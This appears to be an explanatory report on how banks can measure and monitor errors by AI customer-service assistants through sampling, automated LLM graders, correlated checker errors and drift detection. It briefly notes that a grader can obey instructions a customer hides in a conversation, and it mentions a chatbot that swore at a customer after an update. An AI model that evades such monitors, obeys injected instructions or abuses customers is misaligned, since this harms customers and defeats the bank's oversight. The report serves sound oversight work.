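| 3 | 6,000,000 | 18,182 | 1.8 | 12,000 | 1.2 | 500 |
| 4 | 3,000,000 | 9,091 | 0.4 | 3,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,900,000 | 30,000 | 2.7 | 30,000 | 4.3 | |

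The risk-weighted sample should find more errors in total and over five times as many in Tier 2. But the bank can't treat it as a picture of the whole. It has to multiply the errors found in each tier by the number of conversations that each review represents. If reviewers find three errors in Tier 2, one in Tier 3 and none in Tier 4, the estimate is:

(3 × 60) + (1 × 500) + (0 × 1,000) = 680 serious errors a month

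An analyst who left out the weights would apply the rate of four errors in 30,000 reviews to 9.9 million conversations and report 1,320 errors, nearly twice the weighted estimate.

Concentrating reviews on Tier 2 makes the estimate of total errors less reliable. A single error found in the Tier 4 sample would add 1,000 to the estimate, although Tier 4 is assumed to have only 120. If the true total is 900, the standard error (the typical gap between an estimate and the truth) is about 660 errors for the risk-weighted sample and 550 for the even one. The risk-weighted sample gives the more reliable estimate of customers' losses. If each error costs the assumed average for its tier, true losses are £168,000, and the standard error is about £94,000 with the risk-weighted sample and £119,000 with the even one. The bank therefore has to decide whether it wants to count errors or measure harm before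 it divides up the reviews, though neither sample is large enough to do either well in a single month.

Adding the upper bounds for each tier makes the uncertainty look even larger. With the results above, the bounds are about 470 errors for Tier 2, 2,400 for Tier 3 and 3,000 for Tier 4, for a total of nearly 5,900. But all three tiers are unlikely to reach their upper bounds at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises this objection to the rule of three, because combining several of its bounds gives a more pessimistic result than its 5% level implies.

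Within a tier, the bank can look for warning signs, such as a customer asking the same question twice. Suppose 1% of Tier 3 conversations show such a sign, and they contain half of the tier's 600 serious errors. If the bank reviews 6,000 conversations from this 1% and 6,000 from the rest, it should find about 30 errors, compared with about one from 12,000 random reviews. This greatly helps the people who fix the assistant, but the estimate of the tier's total errors is no more precise than with random reviews, because it still depends on the other half of the errors, which remain just as hard to find. If the warning signs covered 90% of the errors, the estimate's standard error would fall by more than half.

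Language models' mistakes may cluster enough to make this worthwhile. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on school maths problems, using about 100,000 versions of each problem with different names and numbers. In three examples, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of a model's failures. One model repeatedly failed when a problem included the fraction 2/7.

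Kim and colleagues used this pattern to find failures faster. Their software tries a batch of problems, notes which ones the model gets wrong and makes similar problems more likely to appear in the next batch. After several rounds it estimates the failure rate, giving less weight to each failure the more it oversampled that kind of problem. To reach the same precision as sampling all problems evenly, the method needed 156 times fewer runs in the best case and only about four times fewer in another.

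Unlike free conversation, maths problems have known answers and a fixed list of things that can vary, so the method would suit a bank's tests better than its live conversations. For example, testers could build questions about foreign transaction fees from a list of cards, countries and amounts, then use the software to find the combinations that the assistant gets wrong.

A bank may review some kinds of conversation more often than others, but every conversation must have some chance of selection. If reviewers never look at questions about opening hours because they seem harmless, no weighting of the sample can account for errors in those conversations.

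Reviewers often choose cases by judgement instead, starting with complaints or cases that look unusual. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for its examiners, permits this but forbids them to generalise from the results to cases they didn't review. In one of its examples, examiners pick 24 of 100 loans, including all those most likely to be in the wrong category, and find that five are. They may report five out of 24, but they may not use that result to estimate a rate for the portfolio. Likewise, a bank that finds 50 serious errors in a review of 500 complaints has those errors to fix, but it can't use them to estimate its overall error rate.

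### What breaks the formula

The rule of three assumes that the bank picks conversations independently, that reviewers recognise every error, that each error is visible in the conversation where it happens, and that the system stays the same. Real samples often violate several of these assumptions.

A random sample of a month that has already ended is reliable even when many errors share a cause, because random selection works however the errors arose. Such errors can make a sample unreliable if its conversations are clustered, such as when they all come from the same day. Suppose an outdated fee document causes 4,000 wrong answers on one day of a 30-day month. If reviewers take all of their 2,000 conversations from a single day, they will find about 24 errors if they pick the bad day and none if they pick any other day. If they spread the reviews over the month, they have a 55% chance of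 finding at least one.

When errors share a common cause, past samples also predict future errors poorly. A clean sample from March can't rule out errors from a faulty document that someone uploads in April.

Shared causes can also lead a bank to underestimate how often its controls fail together. If two safeguards each fail in 1% of cases, both will fail in 1 case in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but in 1 case in 100 if the same outdated document causes all the failures. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show that limits on average success rates are not enough when a hidden factor affects every attempt.

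When reviewers miss errors, a sample provides less evidence. If they catch 80% of serious errors, 2,000 reviews that find none provide about as much evidence as 1,600 perfect reviews, and the upper bound rises from 15,000 errors a month to nearly 19,000. If they catch 27%, like the players in the airport-screening game, it rises to about 55,000. False alarms inflate the count. Reviewers who wrongly flag 2% of sound conversations would report about 600 false errors in a sample of 30,000 that contains three real ones, so a second person has to confirm each reported error before it is counted.

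Older reviews become less relevant when the system changes. The example bank can combine fifteen months of 2,000 clean reviews into a sample of 30,000 only if the assistant, its documents and the questions customers ask all stay the same throughout. If the supplier updates the model on the 20th of a 30-day month, only about a third of that month's reviews describe the new version. Even if those reviews are all clean, they are consistent with an error rate of up to 0.45%.

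Fixing a fault can weaken the evidence from a reviewed sample. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be than the old one. The main way to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure. A bank that corrects its assistant every week may be steadily improving it, but never has a long record of any one version. The bank should record the version with every review and report the count for the current version separately.

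Some harm is visible only across several conversations. A customer in debt might ask about overdraft charges on four evenings and get an accurate answer each time. Only someone who read all four conversations would notice that she was getting deeper into debt and that the assistant had never mentioned that help was available. To find such cases, the bank can sample customers and read everything they discussed over three months. If 2,000 customers had four conversations each, reading them all would take about seven reviewers for a month. If they found no harm, that result would apply to customers rather than conversations.

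Criminals also use more than one conversation. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task that takes several steps, and their calculations also apply to a thief trying to take over an account. Suppose he has to change a phone number, obtain a security code and reset a password, and each attempt at a step succeeds 1 time in 1,000. His chance of finishing within 100 attempts is about 1 in 10 million if every failure sends him back to the beginning, but about 1 in 6,650 if he keeps each step he completes.

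The same test results can therefore support very different claims. In one of the researchers' examples, testers record ten failed attempts at each of four steps. This supports a claim that the chance of completing the task is at most 1% over 169 attempts if failure erases all progress, but over only 10 attempts if progress lasts. The example bank would gain more from cancelling an unfinished phone-number change after each failed attempt than from many more tests in which the attempt fails.

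Other harm never appears in the transcript. An assistant may tell a customer that it has cancelled a £4,000 payment when the payment has actually gone through. A reviewer can catch this by checking the account. It is harder to catch advice that was reasonable given what the customer said but wrong for a reason she didn't mention. After a month, the bank could check whether a few hundred of the sampled customers had paid unexpected charges, complained or fallen into arrears. It could also phone some of them, although people who answer may differ from those who don't.

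The list the computer picks from can also be incomplete. If conversations that crash halfway never reach the archive, the sample will leave out some of the customers the assistant served worst. Someone should compare the number of stored conversations with the number customers started.

### Failures too rare to test for

A failure that occurs in 1 of every 10 million conversations would happen about once a month at the example bank. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that large-scale use can make low-probability events "eventual certainties". Sampling offers little protection against them. To show that a given kind of failure occurs in fewer than 1 in a million conversations, the bank would need to review about three million conversations a month and find no such failure. That would take 2,500 reviewers and cost £125 million a year.

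Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if software has run without failure, and an observer began with no opinion about its reliability, there is an even chance that it will run for as long again before it fails. By the same calculation, if a bank reviews 30,000 conversations and finds no serious errors, there is an even chance that the next 30,000 will also have none. The example bank handles that many in just over two hours. To have an even chance of a month without a serious error, it would have to review a whole month's conversations and find none.

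A bank may already have some confidence in a new assistant because it built the assistant carefully and its earlier ones worked well. Littlewood and Strigini accept such evidence but show that it adds little. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successful launches give 90%, which leaves a 10% chance that the ninth assistant misses its target. Even this estimate assumes that all the assistants are alike and that the bank knows the first eight succeeded.

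Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures did not quite quadruple. Testing reveals frequent faults early, so the remaining ones take longer to find and each repair improves the system less.

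Littlewood and Strigini are mainly concerned with systems such as flight controls, which may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. They agree that testing can establish more modest reliability, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is modest by comparison. But guidelines they cite for safety-critical software in Britain's nuclear industry allowed an assumed failure rate no better than 1 in 10,000 demands. A bank that claims a much lower rate for a generative assistant should expect a sceptical supervisor to ask for evidence.

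Researchers are looking for ways to estimate rare failures with less computation. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, have a model begin many answers, then devote more computation to the beginnings that seem likely to lead to the failure. In their experiments on safety-related tasks, this produced more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling. But the method uses signals from inside the model, which a bank that rents its model may not be able to access. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that one existing method, which searches for inputs that trigger a rare output, often finds none for the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero, which a bank could easily mistake for evidence that the failure won't happen.

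Littlewood and Strigini's better suggestion is to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on the complex software being almost perfect. The example bank can't prove that its payment agent will attempt a disastrous transfer less than once in 10 million conversations, but it can thoroughly test a separate payment limit that would block the transfer.

### What sampling does well

Sampling is good at finding and measuring common faults. If the assistant does something wrong in 1 of 100 conversations, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including an example. If 5% of its answers are confusing, 2,000 reviews will measure that rate to within about one percentage point. A serious error is also easy to find when it is widespread. A wrong foreign transaction fee that went uncorrected for a month would affect about 120,000 of the example bank's conversations, and a sample of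 2,000 would contain about 24 of them.

A sample can also measure how well another control works. Suppose the assistant must pass every customer who mentions a death to an employee. The bank could check 500 random conversations that mention one. If the assistant handed over 450, the control works about 90% of the time, give or take three percentage points. Sampling only from these conversations matters because 500 chosen from the whole month would include hardly any that involved a death. OCC examiners sample for similar reasons, including to decide how far they can rely on a bank's own auditors and to learn about practices that its written policies don't reveal.

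People who read random conversations may also notice problems that nobody thought to look for. A reviewer might see that the assistant has begun advising customers to open a second account to avoid a fee, which breaks no rule on any checklist but could cause trouble later. One such conversation is enough to start an investigation. The example bank can then search all of its stored conversations for the same advice, and may find thousands of cases. The OCC tells examiners to look for the cause of each problem and to consider whether several problems that seem isolated share a cause.

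This is a reason to keep part of the sample random even after the bank has learned where most errors occur. Of the 30,000 monthly reviews, the example bank might reserve 3,000 for conversations chosen at random from all risk tiers. Reviewers would find very few serious errors in these, but they would regularly read the kinds of conversation the bank believes are safe and could find out when it is wrong.

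## Checking every interaction automatically

An automated checker is software, often another language model, that examines each interaction for errors or breaches. It can cover all 10 million of the example bank's monthly conversations, and it should help reviewers find many more serious errors than a random sample would. But most of the conversations it flags will be sound, and the bank can only find out how many errors the checker misses by having people read conversations it did not flag.

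### Rules, classifiers and language models

Fixed rules are the simplest checkers. For example, a rule could pick out every amount in a reply about fees and compare it with the current fee schedule. Rules cost almost nothing to run, and an auditor can read them, but they fail when the wording varies. A rule that searches for "no foreign transaction fee" will miss "you won't pay anything extra abroad".

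A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Staff might label past conversations by whether the customer was in financial difficulty, and the software learns which patterns of words go with each label. It then scores each new conversation, and the bank flags those that score above a threshold it chooses. Classifiers cope with varied wording and are cheap enough to run on every conversation, but they need plenty of examples. Examples of serious errors are hard to collect, since 20,000 random conversations from the example bank would contain about two.

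A language-model grader can work without examples. It receives the transcript and written instructions with questions such as "Did the assistant quote a fee that does not apply to this customer's account?", and returns a verdict, usually with a reason. Staff can add a new question in an afternoon. But the grader costs more to run than a classifier, may give different verdicts on the same transcript, and can follow instructions that a customer has hidden in the conversation. It also can't check a fee properly unless it has the fee schedule and the customer's account type.

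Russia's OTP Bank uses the last two together. According to CNews' *Речевая аналитика Naumen c GenAI помогает «ОТП Банку» лучше понимать клиентов* (2026), conventional machine-learning models grade every call and chat, and a language model handles the ones that require understanding context. Naumen, which supplied the software, reports that the grades are correct more than 99% of the time on seven of eight criteria.

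Even if a supplier's accuracy figure is correct, it is hard to interpret. If employees give the required greeting in 99.5% of calls, software that marks the greeting as given in every call will be right 99.5% of the time. At the example bank, a checker that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99% of the time and would find no serious errors. A bank should therefore ask a supplier for the detection rate and the false alarm rate, which it also measures for its reviewers.

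Sovcombank, also in Russia, has published less flattering and therefore more believable numbers. ProKazan's *Совкомбанк ежемесячно анализирует более 300 тыс. диалогов с помощью ИИ* summarises an article by the bank's managing director for IT. The bank's software grades more than 300,000 dialogues a month against checklists. The minimum accuracy for a checklist item is 70%, and most categories exceed 85%, though accuracy on the hardest sorting tasks is 65–70%. Staff compare the software's grades with human experts' grades every two weeks and test it on a control sample of calls each month. The software can prepare a disputed case for an employee but does not decide who was at fault.

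Both banks' results mostly concern employees' conversations with customers. The Sovcombank executive expects similar software to check AI assistants later, for example to see whether they make promises the bank can't keep.

### Blocking a reply or checking it afterwards

A blocking check examines a reply after the assistant has drafted it and before the customer sees it. It can prevent harm, which a later check can't, but it has to finish in about a second and can examine only the conversation up to that point. Its false alarms also affect customers. If each conversation has five replies and the check blocks 1% of sound ones, it will interrupt about 5% of conversations, or 490,000 a month at the example bank. If employees took over these conversations and spent ten minutes on each, the bank would need about 680 people.

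Having the assistant try again is cheaper, but it weakens the check. If the assistant makes the same mistake three times, and the check has a 90% chance of catching it each time, the mistake has a 27% chance of reaching the customer. A sensible limit would be one retry. If that also fails the check, the customer would get a standard answer approved by staff or be handed over to an employee.

A later check can take several minutes, use the whole conversation and compare it with what happened on the account. The example bank should therefore block replies where the harm is immediate and the test is precise, such as those that quote a fee that isn't in the schedule or contain another customer's account number. It can leave harder judgements to the later check, such as whether the assistant should have told a customer about help with debt.

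The largest published claim about blocking checks comes from Gradient Labs, which sells them and supplies AI agents to financial firms. In March, the company's *The Largest-Known AI Agent Deployment In Banking* (2026) described its work for an unnamed European digital bank with around 10 million users. Gradient Labs says its checks screen every conversation before and after the agent responds and have run 9 million times, and that the agent has a quality score of 98%. The checks look for problems such as complaints, financial advice and attempts to manipulate the agent.

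Nine million is the number of checks, not conversations. Gradient Labs' *Digital banking case study* reports that the agent resolved just over 280,000 conversations, which would mean about 32 checks per conversation if it handled no others. Neither account states how many replies the checks blocked, how many of the blocked replies were sound, or how many bad replies got through, so outsiders can't tell whether the checks work.

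The 98% score exceeds the 95% the bank requires of its human staff, and the bank ran its own assessment before launch. But Gradient Labs gives no sample size. If the score meant that 2% of conversations contained a fault, that would be 200 times the example bank's rate of serious errors. Most such faults are probably minor, such as a missing apology, but the score does not distinguish them from serious ones.

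OpenAI describes a more cautious approach by its customer Gradient Labs. The company's AI agent starts with a small percentage of a client's traffic and takes on more as long as results remain good. Automatic checks flag conversations that may need human review.

### The queue of flagged conversations

The example bank's checker has an assumed detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. In a month it flags:

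1,000 serious errors × 90% = 900

9,999,000 sound conversations × 1% = 99,990

900 + 99,990 = 100,890 conversations

Reviewing every conversation in the queue takes about 84 people, nearly the same as the 83 needed to review a random 1% of conversations. The queue contains 900 serious errors, while the random sample would contain about 10, so the cost of finding each one falls from about £35,000 to £390. Running the checker would add to this, but if grading a conversation cost 1p, the total would be £100,000 a month, less than a third of what the reviewers cost.

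Only one flagged conversation in 112 contains a serious error, mostly because serious errors are rare. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.1%, the queue would still contain about 11 false alarms for every conversation with a serious error.

Banks already have this problem with software that monitors employees' communications for misconduct. *Banks boost AI surveillance but operational gaps stay* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey in which more than 90% of institutions said their systems still produced large numbers of alerts, and 52% called false positives a highly significant problem. There had been no meaningful improvement since 2024, despite higher spending on AI. Shield commissioned the survey and sells monitoring software, so it benefits if banks are dissatisfied with their current systems, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic.

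A long queue of false alarms is also tiring to review. Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders have begun to worry about workers who stop paying attention and miss mistakes because the AI is usually right. The checker helps somewhat, because a reviewer who works through its queue meets about 11 serious errors a month, compared with one every eight months in random Tier 3 conversations. But people searching images missed 30% of targets that appeared only 1% of the time, and if the bank's reviewers did the same, they would confirm only 630 of the 900 errors. The bank should seed this queue with known errors too.

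Summaries would shorten the work. CNews reports that OTP Bank's experts now analyse a dialogue in 20 seconds instead of seven minutes because they read a summary. At that speed, five people could clear the example bank's queue. But a summary may leave out the sentence that was wrong, and a reviewer who reads nothing else would then dismiss a real error.

It makes more sense to adjust the checker for each risk tier. With the same two rates everywhere, and the tier losses assumed earlier, the queue divides like this:

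| Tier | Conversations flagged | Serious errors among them | Customers' losses from those errors | Cost of reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,089 | 90 | £45,000 | £3,800 |
| 2 | 9,160 | 162 | £64,800 | £31,800 |
| 3 | 60,534 | 540 | £81,000 | £210,200 |
| 4 | 30,107 | 108 | £5,400 | £104,500 |

In Tier 4 the bank would spend over £100,000 a month to find errors that cost customers £5,400. It could raise the score at which the checker flags a Tier 4 conversation. If this cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 60%, the bank would find 36 fewer errors, but it would need three reviewers instead of 25. In Tier 2, where each error does more harm, the bank could lower the score and accept more false alarms.

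### Estimating the true error rate from flags

A board member who learned that the checker had flagged 1% of conversations might conclude that 1% were bad, which is 100 times too many. A formula from 1978 corrects for this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model graders:

true rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

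The top line removes the flags that sound conversations would produce anyway. The bottom line scales up what remains, to allow for errors the checker missed. For the example bank:

(1.0089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000

This is the right answer, but it depends on knowing the false alarm rate almost exactly. If the bank believed the rate was 0.95% instead of 1%, the estimate would be:

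(1.0089% − 0.95%) ÷ (90% − 0.95%) = 0.066%, or about 6.6 in 10,000

The bank would report 6,600 serious errors a month instead of 1,000. If it believed the false alarm rate was 1.05%, its estimate would be below zero. To measure that rate to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to review about 152,000 sound conversations. This would take 127 reviewers a month and still leave this whole range of estimates possible.

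Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is worth using. A bank could use its human reviews to measure the checker's accuracy, or it could estimate the error rate directly from those reviews. If the checker is right 90% of the time on both good and bad cases, the corrected estimate is more precise than the direct one only when between 17% and 83% of cases are bad. If the checker is right 99% of the time, more than about 1% of cases must be bad. If 1 in 10,000 cases is bad, the example bank would need roughly 125 times as many human reviews to make the corrected estimate as precise as a direct estimate from a random sample.

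The correction works much better for common faults. If 5% of the assistant's answers are confusing, and the checker again catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of good answers, it will flag 5.45% of conversations. Using a false alarm rate of 0.95% instead of 1% then moves the corrected estimate only from 5% to 5.05%.

Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing human reviews between sound and bad conversations when measuring a checker. For serious errors at the example bank, the rule implies reviewing about 31 sound conversations for each bad one. Most of the uncertainty in the estimated error rate comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rate, which only reviews of sound conversations can reduce. People measuring a checker will still be tempted to concentrate on bad conversations because they are more interesting.

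### Combining many machine grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct machine grades. The bank has the checker grade every conversation and has people grade a small random sample of them. It then measures how far the two disagree in the sample and adjusts the overall machine result by that amount. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the calculation for language-model graders, which in words is:

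estimate = machine rate for all conversations + (human rate in the sample − machine rate in the sample)

In one month, the example bank's checker might mark 5.45% of all conversations as confusing. People then grade 2,000 random conversations and find 92 confusing ones, or 4.6%. The checker marked 100 of the same 2,000, or 5%. The estimate is:

5.45% + (4.6% − 5%) = 5.05%

The human sample alone would have given an estimate of 4.6%. But the machine grades show that the sample had a smaller share of confusing conversations than the whole month, and the method corrects for that. With the assumed detection and false alarm rates, the margin of error falls from about one percentage point to about half a point. Without the machine grades, people would have to grade about 6,500 conversations to match that margin.

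The estimate is right on average even if the checker is biased, because the human grades remove the bias. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the bank can choose how much weight to put on the machine grades, and that with a suitable weight the result is at least as precise as the human sample alone. For serious errors, however, the example bank's best weight would be about 0.009, which would reduce the variance, the usual measure of uncertainty, by less than 1%. If the bank gave the machine grades full weight, the false alarms would make the estimate far less precise than using the human grades alone.

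The method also depends on how the bank chooses the human sample. If staff graded 2,000 complaints and nothing else, the gap between their grades and the checker's could be wrong for other interactions. Most versions also assume that earlier results do not affect which cases people grade next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although some newer ones relax this. The simple formula is therefore unsuitable for a team that keeps sending its reviewers to wherever they last found a fault.

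### How accurate graders are

The 90% detection rate is an assumption, and published tests suggest that a bank should not expect it without evidence. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the answer it judged better in each of 39,716 pairs, and agreed with people's choices 68.34% of the time. People disagree about which answer is better, so no grader could have agreed with all of them. Checking a quoted fee is easier than picking the better answer, but judging whether a reply to a bereaved customer was adequate may not be.

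A grader's accuracy also depends on whose answers it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) scores graders by subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The example bank's checker would score 0.89. In the paper, a model called Mistral Large graded exam answers from two smaller models. On mathematics, Mistral Large scored 0.40 for one model's answers and 0.52 for the other's. On biology, it scored 0.09 and 0.38.

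A bank that replaces the model behind its assistant should therefore measure the checker again, even if the checker hasn't changed. Otherwise the bank could misjudge the new model. In one of Fiedler's biology comparisons, using the checker measurements from one model for both models produced a confident finding that the better model was worse.

The bank can measure the checker's detection rate by planting known errors, as it does with reviewers, and because a checker doesn't tire, the test can include thousands of them. The measured rate is a poor guide to how well the checker catches mistakes that nobody has thought to plant, so staff should add every new type of error they discover to the test.

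### When the checker and the assistant make the same mistakes

A majority vote of several graders can be only slightly more accurate than a single grader. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each model had to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Individually they were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. If three graders were each right 92% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

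The vote added so little because the models tended to go wrong on the same pairs. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the models averaged 71% accuracy, but the majority vote reached only 68%.

Hossain and colleagues convert this correlation into an equivalent number of independent graders:

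independent graders = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

The three leading models are worth about 1.4 independent graders. Ten graders built from smaller, less accurate models had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. A bank that counted ten votes as ten separate pieces of evidence could easily conclude, without enough evidence, that a new assistant was better than the old one. In up to 28% of the researchers' comparisons, counting every vote separately produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each pair of answers once.

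Buying the checker from another company may help less than a bank hopes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they are accurate or share a developer or underlying design. But in Hossain and colleagues' newer tests, leading models from different companies had nearly the same error correlation (0.42) as three models from Google's Gemini family (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a smaller one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the independent evidence, but the combined vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three best models.

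Even a different type of grader may repeat the first one's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster graders. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at higher effort settings. The paper covers only two decision models and does not rule out several explanations, including disagreement among the human graders.

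A second checker would also help the example bank less if it made the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a more expensive model regraded the 100,890 flagged conversations, keeping 95% of the real errors and dismissing 90% of the false alarms. The queue would shrink to about 10,900 conversations, which would take nine people to review. If the second model instead repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 50,900 conversations would remain, and the bank would need 42 reviewers.

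For a bank, the worst case is a checker that makes the same mistakes as the assistant. These studies all used general test questions, so none shows how often this happens in banking. If the checker consults the same outdated fee document as the assistant, it will pass every wrong answer that comes from it, however well it detected errors in tests. A simple rule that compares each quoted fee with the fee the billing system charges would catch these errors. The bank should therefore give its checker a source of facts that the assistant doesn't use, which is likely to help more than adding another language model.

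### Does full coverage make sampling unnecessary?

Companies that sell checking software often present it as a replacement for sampling. Digisensus, in *AI Call & Chat QA Scoring Software*, promises "100% of conversations scored — not a 2% sample". In *The 100% audit dream*, Gupta, a co-founder of the Indian company NoBroker, argues that quality teams review only 2% to 5% of calls, that this share is rarely representative, and that AI has made it practical to check everything.

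Gupta is right that a bank can find much more by checking every interaction. The example bank's checker leads reviewers to 900 serious errors a month instead of 10. It can also cover small groups of customers that a general sample barely includes. Digisensus's software puts all of a customer's calls, chats and emails on one timeline, which could reveal harm that no single conversation shows, such as a billing question the customer asks three times without getting an answer.

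But Gupta's complaint that samples are unrepresentative applies to calls that supervisors pick by hand or that employees know about in advance. A computer can produce a representative sample by picking calls at random. And "100%" is the share of conversations the software has processed, so a checker could reach 100% while detecting only 10% of the errors.

The bank can't learn the detection rate from the flags alone. If the checker flags 900 real errors, it may have missed another 100 or another 5,000, and the flagged conversations will look the same either way. Planting errors helps measure the rate, but only for types of error the bank already knows about. To find out what the checker misses in practice, people have to read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag.

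That is slow work, because a good checker misses few errors. The example bank's checker misses 100 serious errors among about 9.9 million unflagged conversations, or roughly 1 in 99,000. By the rule of three, the bank would need to review about 300,000 of these conversations and find no serious errors to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. This would take 250 reviewers a month and cost just over £1 million. The bank would probably still find an error, since its true rate is slightly above the limit and a sample that size would contain about three.

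A smaller sample supports a weaker claim. If the bank employs 84 people to review the queue and another 25 to read 30,000 random unflagged conversations, and that sample contains no serious errors, the unflagged conversations as a whole could still contain up to about 990 a month. The total would then be between 900 and 1,890, and the checker might be finding as few as 48% of them. That is a modest result for a month's work by 109 people, but much better than having no upper limit. Examiners using the OCC's framework may look for this kind of evidence because the framework covers how banks verify that their controls work, according to National Law Review.

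When staff find a new kind of error in the random reviews, they can write a question about it and have the checker grade the whole month's conversations again.

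## Monitoring for change after launch

Drift is a change in an AI system's inputs, behaviour or results after the bank has approved the system. Customers, the bank or a supplier may cause it, and the system usually keeps running normally. Banks detect drift by comparing current figures with a baseline. Large changes show up within hours, but a doubling of rare errors can take weeks to detect.

### What can change

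Customers' questions change with their circumstances. If interest rates rise, more customers ask about mortgage arrears, and an assistant that has mostly handled questions about card fees gets more of the questions it handles worst. This is data drift, a change in what the system receives. In concept drift, the right response to the same input changes. For example, a customer may use the same words in January and June to ask what a foreign payment costs, but the correct answer changes if the bank raises the price in between.

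After a price change, an assistant can reliably give customers the right price only if someone updates every text it draws on. The agent that Gradient Labs built for a European digital bank uses more than 1,200 help articles, about 50 internal notes and 700 facts that software extracted from old conversations. An article usually has an owner who knows when the price changes, but a fact extracted from a conversation two years ago may not have such an owner.

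Staff also edit the assistant's instructions, the text that tells it how to behave. An instruction to keep replies shorter could lead it to leave out warnings about charges. Even routine updates can go badly wrong. The parcel company DPD took down its chatbot after an update led it to swear at a customer and criticise the company, according to PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?* One post about it had 800,000 views within 24 hours.

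The supplier can change the underlying model without telling the bank. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that in March 2023, developers using OpenAI's GPT-4 noticed changes in how it followed instructions and wrote code, although OpenAI had announced no update. Developers reportedly identified the change on forums after about a week, without any monitoring alert. This is better as an illustration than as a measurement, because nobody could know what every developer's monitoring detected. The example bank would hold about 2.3 million conversations in a week.

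Monitoring that only checks whether each component works will miss a change that alters results without breaking any component. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a hypothetical hedge fund whose supplier upgrades a model. The fund's results shift, but no alert goes off because every component still works.

### Signals and their blind spots

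No single signal reveals every kind of change. The delays below are rough judgements, and actual delays depend on how quickly a bank collects and reads its data.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Likely delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | More errors, or a change in the checker | Hours for a large change, weeks for a small one | Errors the checker can't recognise |
| Handovers to staff | Questions the assistant can't deal with | About a day | Confident wrong answers |
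| Repeat contacts | Answers that didn't settle the matter | Days or weeks | Customers who believed a wrong answer or gave up |
| Complaints | Harm that customers noticed | Weeks or months | Customers who never complain |
| Reversed transactions | Wrong payments and charges | Days or months | Mistakes nobody reports; bad advice |
| Results by customer group | Harm concentrated in one group | Weeks or months | Groups the bank can't identify |

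New questions and new products usually show up first as a rise in handovers, the conversations an assistant passes to staff. TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business* gives the example of a chatbot that once settled up to 70% of queries alone but now passes almost 50% to staff because it can't keep up with changing products. A fall in handovers can be a worse sign, because an assistant that stops recognising bereaved customers also hands over fewer conversations, which the bank's report shows as a saving.

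An outdated document raises the flag rate only if the checker has another source of facts. Otherwise the bank may not discover the problem until it sees repeat contacts, complaints and refunded fees. A change to the instructions or the model tends to affect many subjects on the same day, and it often alters the length or style of replies before anyone has found an error. The example bank handles about 333,000 conversations a day, so it could detect a one-word change in average reply length. But someone still has to read the new replies because, as *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) cautions, observing a changed distribution does not determine whether the change is harmful.

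Complaints are a weak signal of serious errors. Suppose one harmed customer in 20 complains. If serious errors doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 a month, complaints about them would rise from 50 to 100, which is easy to overlook among 5,000 complaints about other things. The other harmed customers may not know that the assistant was wrong, or may blame themselves. Customers who are ill, in debt or unsure of their English may be especially unlikely to complain, so a low complaint rate among them is poor evidence that the assistant serves them well. The bank has to check what happened to their accounts and contact some of them itself.

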